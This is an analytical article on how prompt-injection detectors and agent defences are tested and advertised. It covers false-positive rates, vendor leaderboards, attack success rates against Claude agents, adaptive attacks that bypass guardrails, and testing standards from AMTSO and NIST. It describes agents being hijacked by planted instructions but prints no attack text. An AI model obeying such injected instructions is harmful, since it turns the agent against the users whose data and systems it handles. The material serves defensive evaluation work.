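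An operator can also publish detailed results without exposing the test to automatic collection. The research organisation Epoch AI stores the prompt, answer and score for every question in its tests of AI models, according to its *Benchmarking Hub Update*. Its internal system links each run to the exact version of the code, although the code it made public at the time could differ slightly. Epoch AI puts the records behind a CAPTCHA to make them less likely to end up in training data. For FrontierMath, a set of mostly private mathematics problems, it shows the models' work only on ten public questions.

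The operator of a private injection test could publish each detector's decisions by item number, along with each item's label and attack type but not its text. Readers could then recompute every figure and see whether two detectors miss the same attacks. A hash of the full dataset, published before the first test, would let an auditor confirm later that nobody had replaced any items. After retiring an item, the operator can also release its text so that outsiders can check the label and rerun any detector that is still available.

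## What vendor headline numbers leave out, and why

Many published claims about agent defences don't include a usable false-positive rate, let alone the decision on each test item. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş audited their own system and checked the papers on six other defences for the Model Context Protocol. Three give a usable false-positive rate, two give none, and one gives a rate for something else.

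| Defence | What its paper reports about false positives |
|---|---|
| MCPShield | 2.35% to 29.41%, depending on the underlying language model |
| MindGuard | 0.9% at a strict threshold, up to 38.9% at a loose one |
| Jamshidi and colleagues' layered defence | 3% to 10%, depending on the model; 21.6% with every measure switched on |
| Siameh and colleagues' hardening controls | None for the controls; 2% to 6% for the tool that attacked them |
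| MCP Guardian | None |
| MCP-Guard | None |

Siameh and colleagues claim in their abstract to cut successful attacks by up to 94%, but the average reductions in their table are 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for the three controls. Both can be true if one control did very well in one case. A reader who sees only the abstract would still expect about twice the protection that the table supports.

Jamshidi and colleagues give the fullest account of how a defence hinders its users. With every defensive measure on, the agent completed 78.4% of its tasks instead of 93.5%. An earlier version of their paper listed 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% as false-positive rates, but those were the shares of harmless requests that the defence let through. They have since corrected the table, but anyone who copied a figure from the old version may still be quoting it.

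Six papers about one protocol can't show how common these omissions are across the market. But all six are research papers, which suggests that the omissions aren't limited to marketing material. Peer review doesn't reliably prevent them either. MCP Guardian, the only one of the six to have appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, reports no false-positive rate.

### What the 83% figure counts

In a much larger survey, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 finished agents and found that 83% of the credit they had given for defences had no public evidence to support it.

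In Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an agent can earn up to three points of that credit for each of five controls: input guardrails, isolation, limits on actions, output guardrails and monitoring. The strongest available evidence for each control limits how many points it can earn.

| Evidence for the control | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Published research that tested it, code open to inspection, or a compliance certificate as support | 3 |
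| Technical documentation from the vendor | 2 |
| Inference from the agent's design | 1 |
| None | 0 |

If a vendor's documentation describes an injection detector in technical detail, but the code is closed and nobody has published a test of it, the agent can still earn two points for input guardrails under this table. Those points would count toward the unverified 83%. The figure therefore measures missing public proof and doesn't mean 83% of claims are false. In Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*, Neelou defines independent verification as evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents, so a vendor that shows customers a thorough outside audit under a confidentiality agreement gets no credit for verification.

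The remaining 17% may also overstate tested defences, because it includes credit supported by compliance certificates. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defences, excluding monitoring.

There are other reasons not to rely on the exact percentage. An automated pipeline of AI models collects the evidence and assigns the scores, and people review the outputs it flags and approve the final set. Adversa AI has low confidence in the scores for input guardrails, the category that includes injection detectors. The method is also inconsistent, since the table allows closed products two points but a later passage caps them at one. Adversa AI, which led the project, calls it "independent" in *AIRQ* (2026) but is itself a security company. Still, buyers will usually not find public proof of an agent's defences.

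### Two companies that rank themselves first

Vendors publish more numbers for detectors that are sold separately. GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* compares the company's ModernGuard with three cloud services. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) compares Alice's detector with five others. In each test, the company's own product has the highest F1.

| Test | Detector | F1 | Detection rate | FPR |
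|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardionAI | ModernGuard | 86.3% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| GuardionAI | Azure Prompt Shield | 43.0% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| GuardionAI | Google Model Armor | 18.7% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| GuardionAI | AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Alice | Alice | 85.7% | 82.6% | 5.4% |
| Alice | ProtectAI | 64.3% | 72.3% | 27.5% |
| Alice | Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 62.1% | 51.1% | 7.0% |
| Alice | AWS Bedrock | 56.1% | 46.3% | 9.8% |
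| Alice | Deepset | 55.8% | 95.5% | 77.0% |
| Alice | Azure | 41.2% | 27.3% | 2.8% |

Both companies deserve credit for publishing false-positive rates, because those rates change how useful the detectors look. In the earlier example, a company's agents read 100,000 tool outputs a day, ten of which contain attacks. At GuardionAI's rates, ModernGuard would catch eight or nine of the attacks and raise about 16,300 false alarms. Azure's detector would catch about three and raise 2,400. Few companies could let either detector block outputs automatically, and the choice between them depends on how much harm a missed attack and a false alarm each do, which F1 doesn't take into account.

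GuardionAI's ranking also depends on its mix of test items. Readers can work out the mix from the published scores by rearranging the formula for precision:

π / (1 − π) = (P / (1 − P)) × (F / T)

ModernGuard's precision of 88.1%, combined with its detection rate and false positive rate (FPR), implies that about 59% of the test items were attacks. On such a test, a program that flags everything would get an F1 of about 74%, which would put it in second place, far ahead of all three cloud services.

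The same calculation for Azure's detector, with a precision of 93.5%, gives about 55%. Rounding can't explain the difference, so unless one of the printed figures is wrong, GuardionAI didn't score the two products on exactly the same items. Perhaps some requests failed. Publishing the four counts for each product would have shown what happened.

The six rows in Alice's table are consistent with each other, as all imply that about 34.5% of the items were attacks, but the claims in the text need more care. Johnston writes that Alice had significantly fewer false positives than open-source alternatives. That is clearly true of Deepset and ProtectAI, but Prompt Guard 2's rate of 7.0% is fairly close to Alice's 5.4%, and Azure's commercial service has a lower rate than both. He also writes that Alice scored highest in all 13 languages tested, but the summary includes scores for only Chinese, Dutch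 and French, so a buyer whose users write in English can't tell how the products did in that language. This could matter a great deal for AWS Bedrock, which has an F1 of 0.382 in French and 0.011 in Chinese.

Alice's summary gives a single false-positive rate of 5.4% for all its harmless prompts, which include ordinary questions and "triggering" ones with risky keywords, such as a student's question about how a denial-of-service attack works. Omitting the separate rates may make Alice look worse. If most of the false alarms came from the triggering prompts, its rate on ordinary traffic could be well below 5.4%.

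The table below marks what each page contains. Alice's column covers its public summary; the company offers a fuller report separately.

| Item | GuardionAI | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate and FPR together | Present | Present |
| Number of test items | Missing | "Over 28,000", not divided into attacks and harmless prompts |
| Description of harmless items | Missing | Present, but with one combined FPR |
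| Results by attack type | Missing, though the test had 30 categories | Missing |
| Thresholds | "Medium to medium-high", no values | Missing |
| Attacker's effort | Methods named, no number of attempts | Missing |
| Attacks planted in tool outputs | None listed | None listed |
| Overlap with the products' training data | Missing | Missing |
| Decision on each item | Missing | Missing |

GuardionAI names three attack methods, including one that revises its attacks based on a model's replies. GuardionAI doesn't state whether the attacker saw each guardrail's decisions. If it generated the attacks against one model and then sent the same texts to every product, the guardrails were tested on a fixed list of attacks that wasn't adapted to their decisions.

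The missing settings matter most when the two tests disagree. Azure's detection rates were nearly the same in both, at 27.9% and 27.3%, but AWS Bedrock caught 5.7% of attacks in GuardionAI's test and 46.3% in Alice's. Its false-positive rate was also much higher in Alice's test, as a more sensitive setting would produce. Different attacks, languages or product versions could have contributed too. An AWS customer can't tell from either page which result is closer to what they would get.

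### How 0% and 78.6% can both be right

Results for whole agents can differ even more without either being wrong. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Hijacking the computer-use agent after many tries doesn't disprove the 0% attack success rate for coding, but a company buying that agent can't rely on the coding result.

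Two figures can also differ because only one was measured with safeguards on. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's 0% for browser attacks on Claude Opus 5 holds only with Auto Mode on, the setting that runs both of its safeguards. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% with safeguards and 31.5% without. VentureBeat points out that the lower figure comes from Anthropic's own browser and desktop products, and that the model ships without those safeguards on the API, the service for developers who build their own agents. The 0.5% was therefore measured on a different system from the agents those developers build.

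Before calling two results contradictory, a reader should check that they concern the same model, surface, safeguards and number of attempts. Anthropic makes this fairly easy for its browser extension running Claude Opus 4.5, stating that the attacker adapted and had 100 attempts per environment. It also calls a 1% attack success rate "meaningful risk".

### Testing the explanations

The most obvious explanation is that buyers compare one number. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* reports that vendors routinely claim 95% to 98% accuracy or more. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff imagines a guardrail company that breaks a customer's models with automated attacks, then offers a product that "can catch almost all attacks", and the alarmed security chief signs a large contract. Schulhoff calls the account somewhat speculative, and neither he nor Mindgard offers a survey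 of how buyers decide.

The two leaderboards only partly fit this explanation. Both companies lead with F1, but they print the false-positive rate in the same table, where including it does them no harm. Competition on one number can explain why a vendor puts that number first, but not why it leaves the others out, unless the others are bad or nobody asks for them.

According to Mindgard's account of product trials, many customers don't know how to write realistic attacks, so they ask the vendor how to test its product. These customers will probably ask for the figures the vendor already has, and may not ask for the ones it leaves out.

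Vendors probably do care about false positives, and they are probably most likely to leave the rate out of a claim when it is embarrassing. Although they have less reason to measure false positives because the customer's staff review the alarms and its users lose their work, they have a strong commercial reason to keep false alarms low. A customer notices a blocked task at once but may never notice a missed attack. In GuardionAI's test, the cloud services flagged between 0.3% and 4.7% of harmless inputs and missed most attacks, which suggests they were built to keep false alarms low. This is only weak evidence, because GuardionAI chose their settings. Alice also advertises its low false-positive rate.

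Disclosure can also make a careful vendor look worse than a silent one. When VentureBeat compared four AI companies' reports on prompt injection, the highest published figure was Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic had tested four surfaces and published results with and without safeguards. Google had published no rate for prompt injection. OpenAI gave only a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link its model to outside services, and that score fell from 0.998 to 0.963 between two models. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, an increase that looks small when reported as a drop in robustness.

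The AI Risk Quadrant builds a similar penalty into its scoring, even though Neelou and colleagues advise readers to treat a clean record as "unexamined, not safe". An agent's attack-surface score rises when researchers publish a flaw in it and doesn't fall when nobody has looked for one. A serious published flaw adds up to two points to one of ten factors. If that factor is the agent's use of tools, which has a weight of 15%, the overall score rises by up to 0.6 on a ten-point scale. A rival with the same flaw would appear safer if nobody had discovered it. The method partly offsets this because it awards full marks for a defence only when public evidence supports it, so a vendor that publishes a good test can gain as well as lose. Vendors can reasonably fear that disclosure will reduce their sales, although there is no direct evidence of that here.

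Some results may be missing because software terms sometimes forbid customers to publish test results without the supplier's consent, which could force a tester to leave out a rival. GuardionAI's board ranks four products fifth to eighth without scores. Such terms could explain the missing score for Lakera's commercial service, but the other three products, LLM Guard, Prompt Guard 2 and QwenGuard, are openly available, and Alice published results for Prompt Guard 2. A simpler explanation is that GuardionAI hasn't tested them yet. A ban on customers publishing results also doesn't stop a vendor from publishing its own.

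The last explanation, that results age quickly, has the best support. In Anthropic's browser test, the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5, the next model in the series. Alice's summary dates from August 2025, and any product in it may have changed since. Ageing is a good reason to print the date and version beside a figure, but it doesn't justify leaving out other details.

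### What a vendor may reasonably withhold

Vendors leave out information for security and cost reasons as well as to help sales. Security and cost each justify leaving out some information, but usually much less than vendors do.

| Reason | What it justifies | What it doesn't justify |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could train on published attacks, and attackers could reuse them | Keeping the attack texts private, or delaying details of a flaw until there is a fix | Leaving out the FPR, the counts or the results by type |
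| Every customer's traffic is different | Refusing to promise an FPR for a particular deployment | Giving no FPR on any named corpus |
| A small firm has little labelled harmless data | A small benign corpus and a wide margin of error | Giving no FPR at all |
| Results go out of date | Withdrawing an old figure | Leaving the date and version off a current one |
| A contract forbids publishing a rival's results | Leaving out that rival | Leaving out the vendor's own results |

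Detection rates by attack type are the hardest case for disclosure, because attackers who see a 30% rate for multi-step attacks know which kind to try. Withholding the rate protects customers only if attackers can't find the weakness by trying, and an attacker who can buy access to the product can try as often as they like. Customers also need the rate to decide where to add other protection. A vendor that has just discovered a serious weakness could reasonably tell its customers first and publish after the fix. Another compromise is to report only broad categories, since an entry such as "multi-step attacks: 30%" is useful to a buyer and contains no working attack.

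Small companies struggle to get harmless data because few customers will hand over their email for testing. But they can replay a public benchmark's tool calls, as Liu did. By the rule of three, even 300 independent outputs without a false alarm would rule out an FPR above 1% on such material, at 95% confidence. That bound is far too loose for a busy deployment, but reporting it is much more useful than leaving the FPR out.

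### The critics' case, and their interests

Some critics think better reporting would not solve the underlying problem. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that vendors almost always claim to catch something like "95% of attacks", and that in web application security 95% "is very much a failing grade". Willison (2025) later said the same of 99%, because an adversary will look for the 1% that works. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", recommends changing the agent's design instead. An agent becomes dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents an attacker from using the agent to steal data, even if a detector misses the attack.

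His argument is strong when a determined attacker can keep trying. Even at 99% detection, 20 independent attempts would have about an 18% chance of getting at least one past the detector. The argument is weaker when an attacker plants the same crude text on thousands of web pages and never revises it, because a detector that stops 95% of those attacks prevents real harm. His remedy also takes away useful functions. Neelou and colleagues found all three properties in 98 of their 100 agents, and an email assistant is much less useful if it can't read private mail, read messages from strangers or send anything. Removing the ability to send data also wouldn't stop an injected instruction to delete files.

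If Willison is right that no detector can be the main defence, the false-positive rate matters more. A company would then buy a detector as one layer among several, and would need to know whether the attacks the detector stops justify the legitimate work it interrupts.

Mindgard writes that it has yet to see a guardrail in its customer engagements that adaptive attacks couldn't bypass, and that several customers found a large gap between claimed detection rates and results against realistic attackers. These reports fit the published research on adaptive attacks. But Mindgard sells security testing, and it advises buyers to hire independent testers or specialists. It also doesn't name the products or say how many engagements it had or how many attempts each bypass took, so readers can't check its claims any better than the ones it criticises.

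Mindgard's comparison of the vendors' behaviour to the Volkswagen emissions scandal goes too far. Volkswagen's cars contained software that detected an emissions test and changed how the engine ran, whereas Mindgard describes vendors making sure their products do well on familiar benchmarks. That can produce an equally misleading figure without any intent to deceive.

### Questions for a vendor

A buyer can put these questions in writing before a trial. A vendor that can't publish an answer may still be able to give it under a confidentiality agreement.

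1. Which version and settings produced the figure, on what date, and are those the settings we would get by default?
2. At the same settings, how many harmless inputs did the detector flag, out of how many, and what were they?
3. Did the test include the tools, file types and languages that our agents handle? If not, what have you measured on them?
4. Which datasets did you train on, and which of the test attacks came from the same sources?
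5. What are the counts for each attack type, and which type does the detector miss most often?
6. How many attempts did the attacker have against each target, and could it see what the detector had blocked?
7. Who chose the settings for the competing products, and did you tune those products as carefully as your own?
8. Does a flag stop the agent by default, or does it only write a line in a log?
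9. Who outside your company has tried to break the product, who paid them, and may we read the report?
10. May we run the detector on our own logged traffic, and does your contract allow us to publish the results?

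## Published testing standards and legal limits on accuracy claims

The published standards for testing agent security products are voluntary, so a vendor can leave most of these questions unanswered without breaking a rule. Advertising law requires claims to be true and supported, but it doesn't prescribe what a test report must contain.

The most relevant standard is *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security companies and testing laboratories founded in 2008. AMTSO published a draft on 18 June 2026 and took public comments until 20 July. AMTSO's *Documents* lists the guidelines as adopted and published on 2 September. The provisions described here come from the June draft, and the adopted text may differ.

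### What AMTSO asks of testers

AMTSO defines a false positive as legitimate agent activity or content that the product classifies as malicious, and a false negative as a malicious scenario, action or content item that the product misses. The definitions cover agent activity as well as screened texts because AMTSO wants testers to follow the whole attack where possible. Suppose a product lets the planted resignation email through but stops the agent from sending the letter. A test that counts only screened texts would record a miss, but AMTSO would credit the product with protecting the user. The same product can therefore have quite different detection rates under the two kinds of test.

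The draft sorts results into six outcomes. The counts below are invented, for a test with 200 attack scenarios.

| Outcome | Meaning | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented | The product stopped or seriously disrupted the harmful outcome | 120 |
| Detected but not prevented | The product recognised the attack, but the harmful action still happened | 20 |
| Model refusal | The model refused by itself | 30 |
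| Model recognition | The model remarked that something looked suspicious, but the harmful action still happened | 4 |
| Missed | The attack succeeded and the product did nothing | 20 |
| Inconclusive | The tester can't tell what happened | 6 |

Testers may not credit the product with the 30 refusals, but the draft doesn't specify whether those scenarios stay in the denominator. The product prevented 60.0% of all 200 attacks, or 73.2% of the 164 left after excluding refusals and inconclusive cases. Adding the attacks it detected but didn't prevent raises the second figure to 85.4%. A report needs all six counts so that readers can tell which calculation the tester used.

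Asking the user for approval counts as prevention, so a product that asked before every action could score 100%. AMTSO therefore has testers report approval requests separately from automatic blocks and describe whether the prompt gives a reasonable user enough information to decide.

A test case normally counts as valid only if the attack can cause harm in the same environment without the product. If 40% of the 2,000 attacks in the constructed example would succeed against an undefended agent, 800 would be valid. The detection rate would still be about 91.4% if the detector catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, but the margin of error would grow from 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. If only 0.5% of the attacks could hijack the model, ten would be valid. The tester would then have to find stronger attacks or use a weaker model, and AMTSO warns that results may not transfer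 between models.

AMTSO suggests that an attack that fails this check may still be useful "as a benign or control scenario". Using it as a benign scenario would be a mistake, because the text is still a planted instruction and a detector that flags it hasn't raised a false alarm.

Vendors may supply attacks, provided that no single vendor's attacks have a disproportionate effect on the result. AMTSO sets no numerical limit and asks testers to report the distribution "where feasible". If a vendor had supplied 400 of the 2,000 attacks and its detector had caught all of them, the detector would have caught 89.3% of the other 1,600. Readers could see that lower rate only if the tester reported results by source.

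AMTSO wants false positives tested alongside attacks and reported separately. Its examples include an analyst's authorised database queries, a bulk export to an approved internal destination and a summary of a web page that uses security terms. Most of these are hard cases. In the draft, AMTSO doesn't ask for a representative sample of ordinary traffic or set a minimum number of harmless workflows.

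The configuration requests are much more detailed. A report should give the product's version, deployment mode and settings, along with the agent software, model, available tools and data sources. Where the model's randomness affects results, testers should repeat the runs and report the spread of outcomes. They don't have to publish the raw prompts, tool records and logs, but they should keep them long enough for vendors to dispute a result and, where appropriate, for others to verify it.

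### The older testing protocol

These guidelines concern what to measure. AMTSO's older Testing Protocol Standard, which it developed for products that detect malicious software, covers how a laboratory deals with vendors and the public during a test. The laboratory gives notice of a test and supplies a plan. After the test, AMTSO collects comments on the results and reports whether the laboratory complied with the Standard. AMTSO (2026) announced five such reports in June, and AMTSO (2026) listed new test notices from Virus Bulletin and SE Labs in July.

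A public test plan limits what a laboratory can change after seeing the results. For example, AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test Plan 2026* (2026) commits the laboratory to testing the latest product version available on the day the test starts.

The procedure already covers AI security. According to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), SecureIQLab gave notice of its AI security test by publicly posting a plan on 23 March 2026, and began the test on 4 April. A compliance report on such a test would show that the laboratory followed the procedure, but not that its attacks were difficult or that a product did well.

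### NIST's draft on benchmarks

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces more general guidance, AI 800-2, a draft on testing language models and agents with automatically scored benchmarks. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyze and report the results. ExecutiveGov reports that the draft recommends including confidence intervals or standard errors and stating the limits of any claims.

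NIST released the initial draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In July, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft, so NIST had probably not finished the guidance by then. The practices will remain voluntary even after the guidance is final.

A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations more freedom to design tests around their own goals. Its four-stage method for designing a test applies to agents as well as other AI systems. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October 2026. A bank could use the method to plan a trial of a detector, but if two vendors each designed their own test, their figures would not be comparable.

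### How often research papers make these mistakes

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes ten common pitfalls and reports that all 30 papers checked from leading security conferences had at least three of them. The pitfalls include tuning a threshold on test data, comparing a new method with weak alternatives, and reporting accuracy alone when attacks are rare.

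Arp and colleagues warn against removing items with uncertain labels from test data, because doing so makes the test less representative. This conflicts with AWS's Deception Benchmark, which leaves disputed samples unscored. A tester can avoid choosing between the two approaches by reporting the score both with and without the disputed items.

Large language models have brought further problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examines all 72 papers on language models and security found at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls. The table shows how many papers had each pitfall and, in the last column, how many of those discussed it.

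| Pitfall | Present | Partly or likely present | Discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper doesn't identify the exact model | 53 | 9 | 0 |
| Training data contains test items or other information unavailable in practice | 15 | 32 | 10 |
| Findings are extended to untested models | 14 | 20 | 5 |
| The model can't read the whole input | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| One fixed prompt serves every model, or the prompt is too vague | 13 | 10 | 5 |
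| The model trains on text that models wrote | 10 | None reported | 0 |
| A model assigns labels that nobody checks | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| The model relies on irrelevant features | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Training data comes from the web without a check for tampering | 3 | 17 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or in part, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of these cases. (Evertz and colleagues print 15.3% beside the eight papers with unchecked labels, but eight of 72 is 11.1%.) The counts involve judgement, and reviewers agreed moderately, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. "Likely" means that the reviewers had no direct evidence. Most of the papers cover other subjects, such as finding flaws in code, so the percentages may not hold for research on injection detectors.

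The most common omission is the exact model version, which can change a detection rate a great deal. Evertz and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had used "GPT-4" to recognise hateful posts. One version caught 82.1% of them, while another caught 41.0% with fewer false alarms. If a vendor's detector uses a hosted model as its judge and the report gives only the model's general name, readers can't tell which version's detection rate applies.

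Compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware can matter as much. In one set of tests, attacks extracted a secret in 18.2% of runs on the uncompressed CodeLlama 7B and 69.5% of runs on its most compressed version. At those rates, 2,000 attacks would yield about 360 valid cases under AMTSO's validity rule on the uncompressed version and 1,390 on the compressed one. AMTSO asks for the model's version where available, but only Evertz and colleagues explicitly ask for the compression level.

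Overlap between training and test data also raised scores. When the researchers added a fifth of the test set to the training data of models that look for flawed code, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

### The four documents compared

None of the four documents is binding, so the table records what each recommends. The NIST column covers the agency's public summary, which is much shorter than the draft, so the draft may include items marked with a dash in that column.

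| Item | AMTSO draft | NIST AI 800-2, summary | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction files | Recommends keeping records; omits publication | Names reproducibility as an aim | Omits | Recommends exact model identifiers and full settings |
| Results by category | Recommends | – | Warns that averages can misstate small classes | Omits |
| Benign testing | Recommends, with separate results | – | Recommends measures that reveal false positives | Omits |
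| Tuning disclosure | Recommends listing settings; omits how anyone chose them | – | Recommends separate data for tuning | Recommends reporting fine-tuning, prompts and possible overlap |
| Dropped runs | Recommends reporting departures from the method; omits a run log | – | Warns against removing uncertain items; omits runs | Omits |
| Attacker effort | Recommends testing whole conversations; omits the number of attempts | – | Recommends a realistic threat model | Omits |

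Testers can follow the AMTSO draft, both lists of pitfalls and the CASCADE checklist without publishing the number of attempts per target or a log of discarded runs.

### Who can enforce a standard

Testing laboratories can refuse to certify a product, and AMTSO can find that a laboratory broke its protocol. Neither has authority over a vendor that tests its own product and publishes the result itself.

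Conferences can ask for evidence through artefact review, in which volunteers check whether a paper's code and data are available and work. This affects researchers who want to publish, but not claims on product pages. The 53 papers that didn't identify their models had passed peer review at leading conferences, so reviewers don't reliably ask for this detail.

Buyers have more power because a contract can make a voluntary guideline binding. A limit on false positives is fairly easy to enforce. If a company's agents read 100,000 tool outputs a day, a 30-day trial covers three million, and a contract that allows flags on 0.1% of them allows 3,000, which both parties can count. A promised detection rate needs an agreed test set, held by a third party, because neither side can count attacks that nobody noticed. Small customers may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

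Regulators can act on accuracy claims even without a contract. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an objective advertising claim as deceptive if the company lacked a reasonable basis for it when making it. In April 2025 the FTC announced a proposed order against Workado, which advertised its tool for recognising AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, while guessing would be 50% accurate on equal numbers of human and AI texts.

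Workado had told customers that its tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing. In August 2025, the agency finalized an order that bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence and requires the company to keep that evidence.

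The case resembles a common problem with injection detectors. A vendor that measures its detection rate on typed prompts but sells the product to screen tool outputs also has evidence for a different use from the one it advertises. But the gap between 98% and 53% was unusually large, and the case was settled, so no court decided how much evidence such a claim needs. A seller that advertised the detector in the constructed example as "97% effective" would be harder to pursue, because its precision and accuracy were both about 97%. The FTC could still argue that customers would think the detector catches 97% of attacks.

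The order also requires Workado to hold evidence but not to publish it. A buyer comparing two product pages can't demand a company's test records the way the FTC can during an investigation.

Competitors can also take legal action. In the United States, they can sue over false advertising. In the European Union, an advertisement that compares rival products must compare relevant and verifiable features. A leaderboard without thresholds, item counts or test data could be hard to defend under that rule, though a competitor would have to decide that a dispute was worth the cost.

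### Would a binding standard help?

Opponents of a binding standard would be right to object to a law that named particular attacks or set a pass mark, since attackers would soon outgrow the test and vendors would tune their products to it. Laboratories can instead change the attacks and keep them secret. NSS Labs doesn't show vendors all its test cases in advance, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test* describes a NIST programme that also uses unseen data. But when tests are secret, readers have to rely on the operator, as they do with Lakera's PINT.

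A rule about disclosure would go out of date more slowly, because the product's version, the number of harmless items and the number of attempts by the attacker will matter whatever the attacks look like. The attack categories would still need regular revision, and AMTSO's draft already defers complex attacks across several agents. AMTSO went from public draft to adoption in eleven weeks, much faster than most legislation. Lawmakers could therefore require results by category and leave the list of categories to a standards body.

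That would give the body's members influence over their competitors. Of the 14 people credited as contributing members on AMTSO's draft, six work for security vendors, seven for testing companies, and one is an individual member. Four of the six vendor employees work for Gen Digital or its subsidiary Avira. None works for a developer of leading AI models or for any of the specialist detector companies discussed earlier. AMTSO did invite comments from outsiders. Under its draft, testers would also score equivalent protection equally, however a product achieves it.

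A large security suite may have an advantage in a test of the whole attack because, if it misses a planted instruction, it can still block the harmful file transfer or payment. A small company's detector that only screens text can stop the attack only by catching the instruction. AMTSO reduces this disadvantage by telling testers to match the test to what the product claims to do.

Cost is a stronger reason to expect a mandatory test to favour large vendors. A protected test with 200 scenarios and five repeats takes 1,000 agent runs, and AMTSO's preferred checks before and after it could add 2,000. A laboratory that tests ten products together can share those checks, which lowers the average to 1,200 runs per product, but a small vendor that tests only its own product needs all 3,000.

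A disclosure rule would cost far less if it applied only to companies that advertise a detection rate. They would have to publish the counts, settings, dates and attacker effort behind the figure, which they should already have. The rule would also remove the disadvantage that careful vendors now face when their rivals don't report false positives. Some vendors would probably replace "detects 97% of attacks" with "industry-leading protection", and buyers would then have to ask for the figure before signing a contract.
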